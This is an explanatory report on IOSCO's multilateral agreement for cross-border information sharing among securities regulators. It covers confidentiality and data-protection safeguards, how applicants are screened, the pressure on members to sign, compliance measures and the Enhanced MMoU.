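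In 2010, Congress also protected privileged material, such as legal advice and lawyers' trial preparations. In American courts, someone who shows a privileged document to an outsider can lose the right to keep it secret. Under section 24(f), the SEC does not lose a privilege by sharing a document with a foreign securities or law-enforcement authority. It also cannot be forced to disclose material from such an authority if the authority has in good faith declared it privileged. The SEC's guidance for foreign regulators notes that this protection extends to material from any foreign body that investigates or prosecutes violations of law. The protection does not depend on a foreign secrecy law, but it would not normally cover ordinary evidence such as Larch's bank statements.

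Statutory protection is firmer than a promise, but a legislature can repeal it. In July 2010, Congress also gave the SEC a broad right to withhold records obtained through its inspections of firms, including those it used for surveillance and risk assessment. Eleven weeks later, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress replaced that provision with a narrower one that places the SEC and the firms it oversees within an existing FOIA exemption for financial supervision. It did not repeal the protection for foreign records. If it had, paragraph 12(a) of the MMoU would have required the SEC to consult the other signatories, but they could not have restored the protection.

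Section 24(d) also covers only records that the SEC receives from foreign securities authorities, so an American AI safety institute would need some other legal ground for withholding test results it received from another government.

### European data-protection law

Public-disclosure laws can make a recipient reveal too much. After the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, data-protection law could stop European regulators from sending a file at all.

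The GDPR applies across the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. An authority there can freely send personal data to an outside country if the European Commission has found that the country protects such data adequately. Otherwise, the authority normally needs appropriate safeguards, and the people whose data it sends must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. The MMoU gives private persons no rights, although most of what investigators request under it is personal data, such as names, account records and witness statements.

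The GDPR has exceptions for particular situations, but they are poorly suited to routine exchanges. In 2024, signatories exchanged information more than 6,300 times under the MMoU and the Enhanced MMoU, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024*. A European regulator that could not satisfy the GDPR would have had a valid reason to refuse a request. The GDPR could therefore have become a new blocking law for some of the agreement's most active members.

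The GDPR lets public authorities transfer personal data abroad under an administrative arrangement that contains the necessary safeguards, if a data-protection authority approves it. IOSCO and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national securities regulators, drafted an arrangement and submitted it in January 2019. Six weeks later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, found the safeguards appropriate. ESMA needed separate permission because the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees EU bodies. The EDPS's *Decision concerning IOSCO ESMA administrative arrangement* (2019) granted it. *IOSCO administrative arrangement for the transfer of personal data* (2020), by Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, describes the arrangement as necessary for lawful exchanges with authorities outside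 the EU.

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 4/2019 on the draft Administrative Arrangement* (2019) goes through its terms. Several have no equivalent in the MMoU:

- The recipient protects the data with technical and organisational measures, for example by marking it as personal data and restricting who can open it.
- A recipient that discovers a breach informs the sender as soon as possible and tries to limit the damage.
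- Regulators send only the data they need to send, and keep it no longer than necessary.
- People can ask whether a regulator has sent their data abroad, see the data, and request that it correct or erase them.
- Someone whose rights a regulator has violated can go to a court or another competent body and, where appropriate, receive compensation.

These rights could hinder an investigation. If B were in the EEA, Larch's owner could ask B's regulator whether it had sent her bank records to A, and a truthful answer would alert her to the investigation. The arrangement therefore lets national law restrict the rights, for instance to protect enforcement work, but only as far and for as long as necessary.

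The arrangement's rules on sharing the file with others are close to the MMoU's. A's regulator can give the file to courts, prosecutors or self-regulatory bodies in its own country without consent, if this fits the original purpose and they or the regulator need it to do their work. If it faces a legally enforceable demand, its notice to the sender must state which data are at issue, who wants them and on what legal basis, details the MMoU does not require. It generally needs the sender's written consent and assurances from the new recipient before sending the file to anyone in a third country who is outside the arrangement.

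The arrangement is not legally binding either, although the GDPR requires enforceable rights. It therefore relies on national law for redress and on the sender's power to stop transfers. Disputes can go to non-binding mediation. If the sender concludes that the recipient has not followed the safeguards, it suspends transfers until the two have resolved the issue. A group of regulators that reviews compliance can also recommend ending the recipient's participation. The European Data Protection Board expects national data-protection authorities to approve the arrangement only on condition of full compliance, and to halt transfers if its safeguards are no longer adequate.

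European regulators can therefore stop sending information, but they cannot recover what they have already sent. A person whose bank records leak from a regulator outside Europe still depends on the law of that regulator's country. The Board was also judging a draft and the commitments that regulators would make by signing it. Its opinion is good evidence that the terms of a non-binding arrangement can satisfy strict European law, but it could not show how well the arrangement would protect people's rights in practice.

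### Security, leaks and compensation

The MMoU requires the recipient to use its "best efforts" to protect confidentiality, but it sets no technical security standards and has no rules on encryption, storage or which staff may see a file. It also does not require the recipient to return or destroy the material when the case ends. On the request form, the requesting authority can say how it would like to receive the material, and the examples given are telephone, courier, email and computer disk. A sender can still insist on a secure channel, but must arrange this case by case.

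The MMoU also does not require regulators to report leaks. A's regulator must warn B's regulator before it obeys a court order to disclose a file, but if a hacker copies the same file or an employee sells it, no clause requires A's regulator to tell anyone. This gap is odd, because B's regulator can argue against a court order in advance, but after a theft it may need to act quickly to protect a witness or warn a bank.

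The MMoU does not provide for compensation either. If A's staff leaked the file, the customer might sue the bank or B's regulator under B's law, and the bank might lose business. B's regulator could not recover any of these losses under the MMoU, but it could complain to the other signatories or stop sending files to A.

The 2019 arrangement fills some of these gaps, but only for personal data exchanged between participating European and non-European regulators. When two regulators outside Europe exchange a file, they have only the MMoU's general promise unless they agree on further protections. The same applies to the non-personal information in a company's unpublished accounts or trading strategy, wherever it is sent.

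It is hard to know how much harm these omissions have caused. IOSCO counts about 63,000 exchanges of information between signatories by the end of 2024, so if only one in a thousand had led to a leak, there would have been about 63 leaks. But the MMoU does not require regulators to report a leak, even to the sender, and if two regulators did discuss one, paragraph 11(a) would require them to keep the discussion confidential. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that leaks are rare. Regulators' continued use of the system is slightly better evidence, since they would presumably send less if they kept discovering leaks of their files, but it reflects only the leaks they have learned about.

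## How applicants are screened before they may sign

When A's regulator asks for the Larch Holdings file, B's regulator can rely on a check of A's secrecy laws that other regulators made before A's regulator signed. IOSCO sets out the procedure in Appendix B of the MMoU. Any government regulator that is an ordinary or associate member of IOSCO may apply, even if it knows that it lacks some of the required powers.

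### From application to decision

The applicant sends IOSCO's Secretary General its answers to nine questions, with copies of the laws, rules and regulations that support each answer. Everything must be in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese, so many countries must translate their statutes. The secretariat checks only that the application is complete. According to IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Frequently Asked Questions*, it looks for an answer to every question, a precise legal reference for each answer, the text of the laws cited and a contact person's details.

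One of seven verification teams then examines the substance of the application. The teams are made up of officials from other regulators who have experience in enforcement and sharing information across borders. IOSCO tries to balance each team by region, language and legal system, and includes members from both developed and emerging markets. If someone on the team has a conflict of interest, the next available team takes the application. The team asks the applicant follow-up questions by telephone or email, sometimes in several rounds, and drafts a report on whether the applicant can meet each provision. The applicant can comment on the draft, and the team forwards any comments it has not accepted along with its recommendation.

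The seven teams form the Screening Group, which reviews the report and makes its own recommendation. Three chairs then make the decision, after consulting the chair of the applicant's regional committee. They lead IOSCO's Board, its Growth and Emerging Markets Committee, and the Monitoring Group, to which all signatories belong.

An applicant has several chances to contest a rejection. Before the Screening Group recommends against an applicant, it must state in writing which provisions the applicant lacks the legal authority to meet, and it must hear the applicant on request. The three chairs have the same duties before rejecting an applicant. The applicant can then ask the Board for a review, which takes place at the Board's next meeting at least 30 days later. The Board may confirm the decision or substitute its own. The review is not fully independent because the Board's chair is one of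 the three who made the original decision, though IOSCO's conflict-of-interest rules might keep the chair out of the review.

IOSCO tells applicants to expect screening to take a few months, partly because the Screening Group meets only three times a year. Most members have already signed up, so the group now has few applications to process. IOSCO says the group reviewed eight applications for the MMoU and handled nine for the Enhanced MMoU in 2024.

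IOSCO posts the answers of successful applicants on a website for its members, and signatories are supposed to keep their answers up to date. B's regulator can therefore look up which statutes A's regulator would use to protect the Larch file and to answer a request from B.

### The nine questions

The table summarises what IOSCO wants to know. The last column gives examples of laws that could cause an applicant to fail.

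| Question | What the applicant must show | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can obtain records of trades, payments and account holders, and find out who owns local companies | It can demand records only from firms it licenses |
| 2 | It can take statements from people with relevant information | Neither it nor any other agency can interview people for this purpose |
| 3 | It can give foreign authorities these records and statements, and documents from its own files | It may share what it already holds but may not collect anything new |
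| 4 | It can help in cases about fraud and manipulation, share offerings, brokers and funds, or exchanges and clearing | It has no authority over derivatives and cannot help with cases about them |
| 5 | It can help when it has no interest of its own in the case | It may investigate only breaches of domestic law |
| 6 | The law requires somebody to keep the records | Companies need not record who holds their shares |
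| 7 | Secrecy and blocking laws do not prevent it from helping | Bank secrecy has no exception for foreign regulators |
| 8 | The recipient may use the material for all the permissible uses | Material sent abroad may not support a criminal prosecution |
| 9 | It can keep foreign requests and foreign material confidential | Any ministry may inspect the regulator's files |

For question 1, applicants must explain whether they can compel information from people they do not regulate, such as a broker who failed to register, and describe the penalties for refusing. A power to request a bank file is of little use if the bank can ignore the request or pay a trivial fine.

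In some countries the securities regulator cannot get bank records directly and must go through another public body. IOSCO accepts this if the applicant shows that the other body will also act on behalf of a foreign regulator, and that its grounds for refusing and its secrecy rules are compatible with the MMoU. IOSCO usually needs a written commitment from the other body. Without one, an applicant could pass the screening by relying on the powers of an agency that has not committed to using them for foreign regulators.

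The questions about company ownership matter most for places like C, where Larch is registered. The applicant lists every kind of company, trust and partnership that people can set up there. It also explains how ownership changes hands, who records the change, and how the applicant can get the record. Bearer shares are hard to trace because they belong to whoever holds the certificate, so an owner can pass them on without telling any registry.

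Question 6 covers how long records must be kept. A regulator may have the power to demand a record that the bank has already lawfully destroyed. IOSCO regards five years as the normal period for keeping records. In the Amro case, the SEC was asking in 2009 for documents from as early as 2000, so even in a country that met this norm, the records might no longer have existed.

IOSCO's guidance confirms that the standard for obtaining witness statements is low, since an applicant should "at least" be able to take them from people who volunteer.

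In question 5, IOSCO asks about two situations that national laws may treat differently. In the first, nobody has broken the applicant's law because everything happened abroad. In the second, the conduct would have been lawful even if it had happened in the applicant's country. If C's statute lets its regulator assist foreign authorities only with offences that C recognises, the regulator might be able to help in the first situation but not the second. It could not then question the lawyer's sister, and it would fail the screening.

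### Question 9: protecting other countries' information

The first eight questions cover whether the applicant can help others, and only question 9 covers what happens to material the applicant receives. There, IOSCO asks which laws protect requests and the consultations around them, as well as the documents and information that foreign authorities send. Its guidance divides this into four points.

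An applicant first describes the secrecy duties of its staff. The description must cover the chair, board members and anyone acting on the applicant's behalf, which presumably includes outside lawyers and consultants. If the applicant has an internal code of conduct, it sends a copy.

Applicants also state the penalties for breaking these confidentiality duties. The penalties may be administrative, criminal or based in employment law. IOSCO's guidance sets no minimum, so an applicant could give a satisfactory answer whether a leak in its country leads to prison or dismissal.

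Third, the applicant must explain which other authorities in its country could obtain foreign material, in what circumstances, what they could use it for, and what secrecy rules apply to them. If A's tax code let the tax office inspect any public body's files, the tax office could read the Larch file without the consent that paragraph 10(b) of the MMoU requires, even if A's regulator handled the file carefully. The applicant must also describe the rules that bind prosecutors.

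Lastly, the applicant explains what legally enforceable demands it might face and how it could resist them. An American applicant would need to describe the protection in section 24(d) and its exceptions.

It is less clear how strong these defences have to be. IOSCO wants the applicant's rules to be "consistent with the relevant provisions in the MMoU", but the MMoU allows disclosure once a regulator has warned the sender and asserted any available exemptions. On that reading, a country with few exemptions could still pass if it described them accurately. The answers to Question 9 would then show other signatories how strong the protection is but would not guarantee that it is strong, so a cautious regulator would read them before sending anything sensitive.

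### The Appendix B list

An applicant that fails learns exactly which provisions it cannot meet. It can then commit in writing to IOSCO to seek the missing powers, which puts it on the Appendix B list. A regulator that already knows it lacks the powers can make this commitment in its first application. The regulator can promise only to seek the powers, because changing a statute is up to the legislature. IOSCO leaves each country to decide how to change its law.

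The list is public, although IOSCO lets a regulator keep its own listing confidential. A listed regulator cannot yet make requests under the MMoU, but it gets a precise finding from foreign experts, which it can show to ministers and legislators who might otherwise see the proposal as a regulator asking for more power. Being listed may also help it get information by other routes, because many countries consider whether a regulator is willing to cooperate when deciding whether to help it.

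Once the law has changed, the regulator updates its answers on the missing powers and confirms that the rest are still accurate. A verification team then checks the new law as before. The Screening Group will also look at draft legislation on request. This is useful because a country that passes an inadequate law may wait years for another chance to amend it.

IOSCO created two tiers of signatories for the Enhanced MMoU, one for regulators with all of the additional powers and another for those with only some of them. The original MMoU has no tier for regulators with only some of the required powers, so a regulator that lacks even one cannot become a signatory.

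In 2010, about two in five of the regulators that had gone through the full process still had a legal gap to close. In January, 64 of IOSCO's 115 eligible members had qualified and 46 had committed to changing their law, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Completes Global Framework To Fight Against Cross-Border Market Abuse* (2010). By June there were 67 signatories and 43 members listed as committed to changing their law, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight Against Cross Border Securities Market*.

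The figure of 43 countries is better evidence of how far national laws fell short of the MMoU's requirements eight years after its adoption than of reviewers uncovering hidden problems. IOSCO was pressing all its members to apply at the time, and some probably applied knowing that they would fail.

The gaps also extended beyond poor countries and offshore centres. The twelve regulators that IOSCO had just invited onto the list in January 2010 included those of Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Malawi and Zambia. Sweden later appears in *Signatories to the IOSCO MOU*, a list held by the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator.

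The list of members committed to removing obstacles to signing has since shrunk. IOSCO's *Annual Report 2010* (2011) gives 37 such members and 80 signatories. At the end of 2024, six ordinary members remained on the list and there were 130 signatories.

### South Korea and Uruguay

The regulators of South Korea and Uruguay moved from the list to full membership in June 2010. IOSCO announced that both countries had made the legal changes needed to close the gaps reviewers had found, but it did not describe the changes.

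Uruguay's dates give some idea of how quickly this can happen. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Welcomes 50th Signatory In Fight Against Cross Border Market Misconduct* (2009) reported in March that IOSCO had invited Uruguay, Argentina, Colombia, Egypt and Macedonia onto the list because of gaps in their legal systems. In December, the Uruguayan General Assembly's *Ley Nº 18.627 Mercado de Valores* (2009) set new rules for the securities market, its exchanges and everyone active in it, and left the detailed instructions to the central bank's financial-services superintendency. Uruguay qualified six months later.

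The sequence suggests that the new law supplied what was missing, but it does not prove that the screening caused the law. The law was a general reform of the securities market, and a legislature seldom drafts and passes one in nine months just to satisfy a foreign questionnaire. More likely, a reform was already under way, and IOSCO's findings influenced some of its clauses or gave ministers a reason to hurry.

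South Korea's financial regulators signed the Asia-Pacific agreement on supervision in March 2024, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC and FSS Join APRC MMoU to Strengthen Supervisory Cooperation* (2024). Although the country's law had once fallen short in screening, its regulators hosted a meeting in Seoul in June 2025 of IOSCO's enforcement committee and the Screening Group, which reviews other countries' laws, according to The Asia Business Daily's *23 Capital Market Supervisory Authorities Gather in Korea*.

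### Switzerland and the right to be told

Switzerland signed on 15 February 2010. It was probably the third country to leave the list that spring, since the list shrank by three members between January and June while the number of signatories rose by three. Its regulator, FINMA, can now collect and send client data that bank secrecy would otherwise protect, so a US regulator facing another case like St. Joe would not need a New York judge to fine the bank.

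However, Article 42a of the Swiss act on financial market supervision normally requires FINMA to inform a bank's clients before it sends their information abroad. The client has a right to be heard and then has ten days to challenge the decision in the Federal Administrative Court. FINMA may postpone informing the client if advance notice would defeat the purpose of the request, but it must inform the client afterwards, according to the translation at droit-bilingue.ch.

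If B were Switzerland, Larch's owner could therefore learn of the American-style investigation in A before A's regulator received any of her bank file, unless FINMA made an exception. She could also appeal just to gain time.

The Swiss government thinks people do this. The Département fédéral des finances' report on a proposed reform, *Modification des dispositions de la loi sur la surveillance des marchés financiers* (2024), found that most of those who used the procedure were under well-founded suspicion of insider dealing or market manipulation, and that they often used it more than once. Even an appeal that the court eventually rejected had delayed the transfer. Meanwhile, Swiss authorities were receiving prompt answers to their own requests abroad. Only Liechtenstein involves clients to a similar extent, according to the law firm CMS's *Switzerland boosts administrative cooperation between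 international authorities*.

Postponing the notice did not solve the problem, because a Swiss court might still rule after the transfer that FINMA should never have sent the file. Foreign regulators disliked this possibility, since a defendant could then ask the foreign court to exclude the file and any evidence investigators had found by using it.

The argument for the procedure is that innocent clients also have secrets and a transfer is hard to undo. The Swiss government accepted that it was weighing individual rights against the public interest in fair markets. It argued that someone who chooses to trade on a foreign market should expect its regulator to need information about the trades. It also pointed out that clients regularly sign waivers letting their banks send similar information abroad informally, without a right to be heard.

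The government's first proposal included an option to abolish the procedure for all requests. It adopted a narrower bill in September 2025, according to the law firm Bär & Karrer's *Federal Council Adopts Dispatch On The Amendment To The Rules* (2025). Under the Feuille fédérale's *Loi sur la surveillance des marchés financiers* (2026), clients would lose these rights if the request concerns insider dealing or manipulation and their trades relate to the foreign market. CMS puts such cases at 65% of all requests, so the exception is large. FINMA would still have to check that the request was proportionate and that the recipient would respect confidentiality and the limits on use.

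Switzerland has thus remained a signatory while its own government believed that suspects were using Swiss law to delay foreign investigations. The present rules took effect in 2016, so the original reviewers could not have examined them in this form, though they might not have rejected them. IOSCO asks applicants about any conditions on their help, but the MMoU sets no deadline for answering a request, so a law that only delays the answer does not clearly breach it.

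### Limits of a review on paper

The Swiss case points to the method's main weakness. Under Appendix B, verification covers only whether the applicant's answers accurately reflect its legal authority, based on the laws it cites. A regulator could therefore pass with excellent statutes but too few staff to answer foreign requests, or with strict secrecy laws that nobody enforces.

Even the legal check depends heavily on the applicant. IOSCO warns applicants that the verification teams, the Screening Group and the three chairs are not experts in interpreting their legislation. The reviewers see the provisions the applicant has chosen to send, often in translation. If an official forgets that an archives act opens old government files to historians, or does not know how courts have interpreted a secrecy clause, a foreign reviewer may not notice. Appendix B does not require an opinion from an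 independent local lawyer. Follow-up questions help, as does including people on each team who know the relevant type of legal system, but neither makes up for a statute missing from the application.

One reason to accept a limited test is that officials can carry it out by email alongside their normal work. It also produces a specific result that an applicant can act on. And it is relatively uncontroversial, because telling a country that its banking act lacks an exception for foreign regulators is easier than telling it that its officials are corrupt. In June 2010, reviewers found that Syria, Saudi Arabia and Iceland met the requirements. Jane Diplock, who then chaired the Executive Committee, wrote in IOSCO's 2010 annual report that countries with little in common geopolitically had put aside their differences to sign. They might have found this harder if the reviewers had also judged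 each country's courts and civil service.

The drawback is that the other signatories learn less about each member, and some make further checks. FINMA's *Ability of foreign financial market supervisory authorities to provide administrative assistance* describes a list of foreign authorities, meant for Swiss banks and other firms that send material abroad directly. These firms may assume that a listed authority will protect the information and use it only for the proper purpose, unless something suggests otherwise.

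For anyone sharing secrets, the largest omission is information security. None of the nine questions covers computers, encryption, staff vetting or physical access to files. IOSCO learns that an employee who sold a file would be breaking the law, but not whether anyone would detect the sale. Signatories can raise concerns about a member's conduct after it has signed, but by then the file may already have leaked.

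Tax authorities use a more demanding test. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014, banks tell their local tax authority about accounts held by foreign residents, and tax authorities exchange this information automatically every year. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, an OECD-hosted body with more than 170 members, assesses whether participants can keep the data safe.

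Its assessors include information-security specialists from tax administrations. They examine secrecy laws and penalties, as IOSCO does, but they also examine how, in practice, the authority vets and trains its staff, controls access to buildings and systems, stores and destroys data, and detects and responds to breaches. A country that falls short receives recommendations and normally has to act on them before other countries send it data.

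The difference partly reflects what the authorities exchange. A securities regulator sends one file at a time and can withhold it if it distrusts the recipient. Automatic exchange covers whole populations of account holders, most of them not suspected of wrongdoing, so a single breach could expose far more people. Assessing systems also takes more specialist work than reading statutes, and requires a country to show foreigners where its defences are weak. The Global Forum keeps its detailed findings confidential for that reason, so the public cannot judge how strict it is.

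An assessment also does not prevent every breach. In 2019 a hacker stole the records of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, although Bulgaria was already taking part in the automatic exchange.

The tax system also differs in letting countries with weak security send data to others before they are ready to receive any. Under the MMoU, a regulator that could supply everything its peers wanted but could not protect their files would be unable to sign, so its peers would not have its formal commitment to help them.

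## How regulators were pressed to join and are held to their promises

When IOSCO adopted the MMoU in 2002, it only encouraged its members to sign. A regulator that stayed outside kept its vote and its committee seats, and could still ask for help under bilateral agreements. To sign, a regulator might also have to ask its legislature for an unpopular change to bank secrecy, which some countries use to attract foreign customers. Over the next twelve years, IOSCO gradually increased the disadvantages of staying out.

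### Deadlines and lost votes

IOSCO first applied pressure in April 2005, when the MMoU had 26 signatories. The Presidents' Committee (the heads of all ordinary and associate members) made the MMoU the international benchmark for enforcement cooperation. IOSCO's *Resolution of the Presidents Committee on the International Benchmark* set 1 January 2010 as the target date for each country's main securities regulator to sign or formally commit to seeking the powers it lacked. The rule was stricter for regulators applying to join IOSCO, which had to sign the MMoU to become members.

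Existing members could meet the target with a commitment alone. Only 54 had applied to sign by April 2005, but by January 2010 all but five of the eligible members had either qualified or made the commitment. However, a commitment required little of a regulator, which could stay on the Appendix B list for years while its legislature did nothing.

In 2010, IOSCO asked every regulator on that list to apply for full status by 1 January 2013. It also decided to publish the names of members that had not applied at all. Two years later, 40 members were still outside the memorandum, and IOSCO warned that those who missed the new deadline might lose influence over its decisions. IOSCO presented this as a way to help regulators struggling to win support from their governments and legislatures. This is plausible, since a regulator could now tell the finance minister that the country was about to appear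 on a public list.

IOSCO published the list of non-signatories in February 2013. In September, with 28 members still outside, the Presidents' Committee agreed on a series of penalties, which IOSCO (2013) sets out with their dates:

- From 30 September 2013, non-signatories could not nominate candidates for leadership positions.
- From 31 March 2014, IOSCO would ask non-signatories already in such positions to step down.
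- From 30 June 2014, they lost their places on the policy committees.
- From 30 September 2014, they lost their votes.

A member gets its vote and committee places back when it signs. IOSCO (2014) extended the suspension to all the Board's other committees and task forces, and noted that IOSCO was revising its by-laws to require signature for ordinary (full) membership. According to IOSCO, this requirement was in place by 2022. It does not seem to have forced out older members, since a few ordinary members had still not signed at the end of 2024.

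These penalties probably mattered most to regulators that wanted a say in IOSCO's standards. A small regulator that had never sent anyone to a policy committee would have lost little besides its vote.

### Pressure through markets

IOSCO's penalties fall on the regulator, but the legislature decides whether to change the law. Legislators may pay more attention to banks and companies that are losing business abroad.

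As of 2013, two markets already had rules that could have this effect. According to Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation*, India required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to be resident in a country that had signed the MMoU or had a bilateral agreement with the Indian regulator. Hong Kong's SFC expected overseas companies seeking a local listing to be incorporated in a place with arrangements for reasonable regulatory cooperation.

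Neither rule made the MMoU compulsory. India accepted a bilateral agreement instead, and Hong Kong's wording was broader. But a regulator that signed the MMoU could satisfy India's rule, and probably most of Hong Kong's, without negotiating with India or Hong Kong. The rules also benefited the markets that imposed them, so India had a reason to keep its rule whether or not other countries adopted one.

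IOSCO tried to spread this approach in the 2013 resolution by asking members to consider taking precautions when they license, supervise or investigate firms and people linked to non-signatory countries. Each regulator could choose its own precautions. For example, it might ask a fund manager from a non-signatory country more questions before granting a licence.

One objection to such rules is that they hurt honest investors and companies for their legislature's inaction. The rules are easier to defend where a country's regulator cannot supply the records an investigator would need. It is unclear how many countries changed their laws because of such rules.

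### Growth in signatories

The table combines the counts IOSCO gave at different times. Some of its statements do not say how many eligible members were still outside.

| Date | Signatories | Eligible members outside |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | – |
| April 2005 | 26 | – |
| January 2010 | 64 | 51 |
| Annual report for 2010 | 80 | – |
| 2012 | 82 | 40 |
| September 2013 | 97 | 28 |
| 2014 | 103 | 23 |
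| October 2022 | 129 | – |
| End of 2024 | 130 | 27 |
| February 2026 | 131 | – |

The number of signatories had almost stopped growing by 2012. Then IOSCO threatened to limit non-signatories' influence, and 15 more regulators signed by September 2013. The timing suggests the threat sped up at least some of them. The threat is unlikely to explain all 15, because changing a law can take years and some countries must have started earlier. IOSCO was also offering technical help with applications and new legislation.

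The 2013 deadline does not seem to have led reviewers to pass weak applicants on a large scale, since IOSCO missed it by a wide margin. According to Global Custodian, 23 members that had formally committed to changing their laws were still outside the memorandum that September, so IOSCO was willing to leave them out until they did.

IOSCO (2026) counted 131 signatories on 9 February. In May, the signatories welcomed Belize's Financial Services Commission as the latest to join, but Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) does not say when it signed, so the count of 131 may or may not include Belize.

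Belize is probably the 131st signatory to the MMoU. *Investigatory assistance and exchange of information*, a list of partners from Hong Kong's regulator, the SFC, showed 128 signatories in July 2026. Adding Belize, the SFC itself and mainland China's regulator, none of which are on the list, makes 131. If the list is missing another signatory, the total could be 132.

At the end of 2024, 27 of the 157 eligible members had not signed. IOSCO counts seven of these as ordinary members, six of them on the Appendix B list, so the other 20 or so should be associate members. Its figures are slightly inconsistent, because it reports a total of 129 ordinary members but counts 125 that had signed and seven that had not.

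The SFC's list shows only a 2004 bilateral agreement with the Philippine securities regulator, so that regulator is probably still outside the MMoU. The list is not conclusive, since it also leaves out Belize.

### Complaints about a signatory

A regulator may become less cooperative after it signs. A new government might restore bank secrecy, for instance, or a court might rule that the regulator cannot send files abroad.

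All signatories belong to the Monitoring Group, which meets once a year. If B's regulator believes that A's regulator is no longer willing or able to do what it promised, it can bring the matter to the group. The group only makes recommendations, and the three chairs who decide on applications also decide on complaints. The signatory has a right to a hearing and, if the chairs expel it, to a review, much as an applicant does.

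Under Appendix B of the MMoU, the possible measures are, in order of severity:

1. giving the signatory a set period in which to comply;
2. a peer review of the part of its work that is causing problems;
3. a public notice that it is not complying;
4. suspension for a set period;
5. termination of its participation.

Expulsion also hurts the regulators that impose it. If C, where Larch Holdings is registered, were expelled for answering only half of the requests it receives, the other signatories might lose those answers too. They would lose most by expelling a large financial centre, where many of the records they need are kept. A regulator may also be reluctant to complain about a counterpart whose help it will need in its next case. The milder measures are therefore likely to matter more than expulsion.

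In May 2024, IOSCO's Board approved a Compliance Handbook, which took effect in October. It sets time limits for handling complaints and creates a Compliance Triage Group to make the first decisions on them. IOSCO says the handbook clarifies the existing framework and is meant to make the process efficient, fair and transparent. It came 22 years after the MMoU, which may mean that signatories had seldom used the formal procedure, or that it worked slowly when they did.

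IOSCO does not appear to have announced that it has suspended or expelled any signatory. Its 2024 annual report describes the compliance procedures but mentions no such case. IOSCO may still have privately warned some signatories or set them deadlines, since it does not have to make every measure public.

### Russia's regulator since 2022

IOSCO's toughest known action against a signatory came outside these procedures. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, IOSCO barred the Bank of Russia, which regulates the country's securities markets, from all IOSCO processes and meetings. It did the same to Belarus's finance ministry and a Russian industry association. On 2 May 2022 the Board resolved that none of the three could resume active membership without a formal Board decision.

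IOSCO refers to the conflict in Ukraine in its statement on these measures, but does not mention the MMoU or accuse the Bank of Russia of mishandling requests. The SFC still listed the Bank of Russia as an MMoU partner in July 2026. The Bank of Russia therefore seems to be shut out of the Monitoring Group's meetings but still a signatory.

Even while the Bank of Russia remains in the MMoU, each regulator can refuse its requests on public-interest grounds without waiting for a collective decision. Keeping it in also has a small advantage for the others, because its promises about how it will use their files remain in place. If IOSCO expelled the bank, only its promise of confidentiality would clearly survive.

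### The Enhanced MMoU

IOSCO also raised the idea of a higher standard in the 2010 resolution that set the 2013 deadline. Its members endorsed the text of that standard, the Enhanced MMoU, in May 2016, and applications opened in April 2017. The Enhanced MMoU adds five main powers, which IOSCO abbreviates as ACFIT. The table is based on IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Power | What the regulator must be able to do | Limit |
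|---|---|---|
| Audit papers | Obtain auditors' working papers and communications about a company's accounts | It may need a court, prosecutor or other authority to get them |
| Compelled attendance | Have a witness penalised for failing to appear at an interview | The witness may still refuse to answer questions |
| Freezing assets | Freeze assets, or help the foreign regulator find out how to have them frozen | It does not need a power to freeze assets for a foreign regulator |
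| Internet records | Obtain a subscriber's identity, payment details, network addresses and session times | The provider does not have to hand over the content of messages |
| Telephone records | Obtain a subscriber's identity and the numbers, dates and durations of calls | The phone company does not have to keep records for any minimum period |

The fullest form of the agreement also covers call recordings and electronic messages that regulated firms keep, including their content. It does not require regulators to intercept calls.

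In the Larch case, these powers could help A's regulator with the hardest thing to prove, that the lawyer told his sister about the takeover bid. Phone records could show that he called her an hour before she bought the options, though not what he said. C's regulator could compel her to attend an interview, but she might be entitled to stay silent. If C's law allowed it, the regulator could also have her $1.7 million profit frozen before she moved it. Audit papers would be more useful in a case of false accounting, and US regulators had long struggled to get them from China.

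Some regulators cannot obtain phone or internet records, which in many countries only the police or prosecutors can demand. The Enhanced MMoU therefore has two lists of signatories. Regulators on Appendix A.1 have all the additional powers. Those on Appendix A.2 have the powers over audit papers, attendance and assets, but have not qualified for the full set of powers over communications. The Appendix A.2 regulators include those of Britain, Australia and Switzerland, which might otherwise have been unable to join. An investigator can check the lists before deciding what to request.

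The two lists also allow a milder sanction. If a signatory loses its power to get phone records, the three chairs can move it from Appendix A.1 to Appendix A.2 and keep the rest of its cooperation.

IOSCO's *Resolution on the Implementation of the Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2017) contains the full text of the enhanced memorandum, which fills several gaps in the MMoU. A regulator must acknowledge a request within seven working days and, if asked for a progress report, provide one within another seven. A regulator that receives unsolicited information may use it to investigate breaches and enforce its own securities laws, which the MMoU does not make clear. A regulator that withdraws must still observe the limits on using information as well as those on disclosing it. The enhanced memorandum still sets no fixed deadline for answering a request and does not require a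 recipient to report a leak.

Applicants that rely on a court or another agency for some of the powers must also show that this route is quick, certain and confidential, and that repeated legal challenges will not obstruct it. This test does not seem to cover every source of delay, since Switzerland has signed even though client appeals delay its answers to requests.

### Slower uptake

IOSCO has put much less pressure on its members to sign the Enhanced MMoU than it did for the original. It wants all MMoU signatories to move to the enhanced version eventually, but it has set no deadline and keeps no public list of regulators committed to changing their laws. Members that do not sign keep all their rights in IOSCO.

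The Enhanced MMoU had 30 signatories in May 2025, after Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* (2025). The total does not appear to have risen since. In December 2025 the SFC listed 20 entries on Appendix A.1 and nine on Appendix A.2, which makes 30 signatories because one entry covers two South Korean bodies. The SFC's list of partners from July 2026 shows no additions, although it may be slightly out of date. Spain is the only European Union country on the lists, and Japan and mainland China are not on them.

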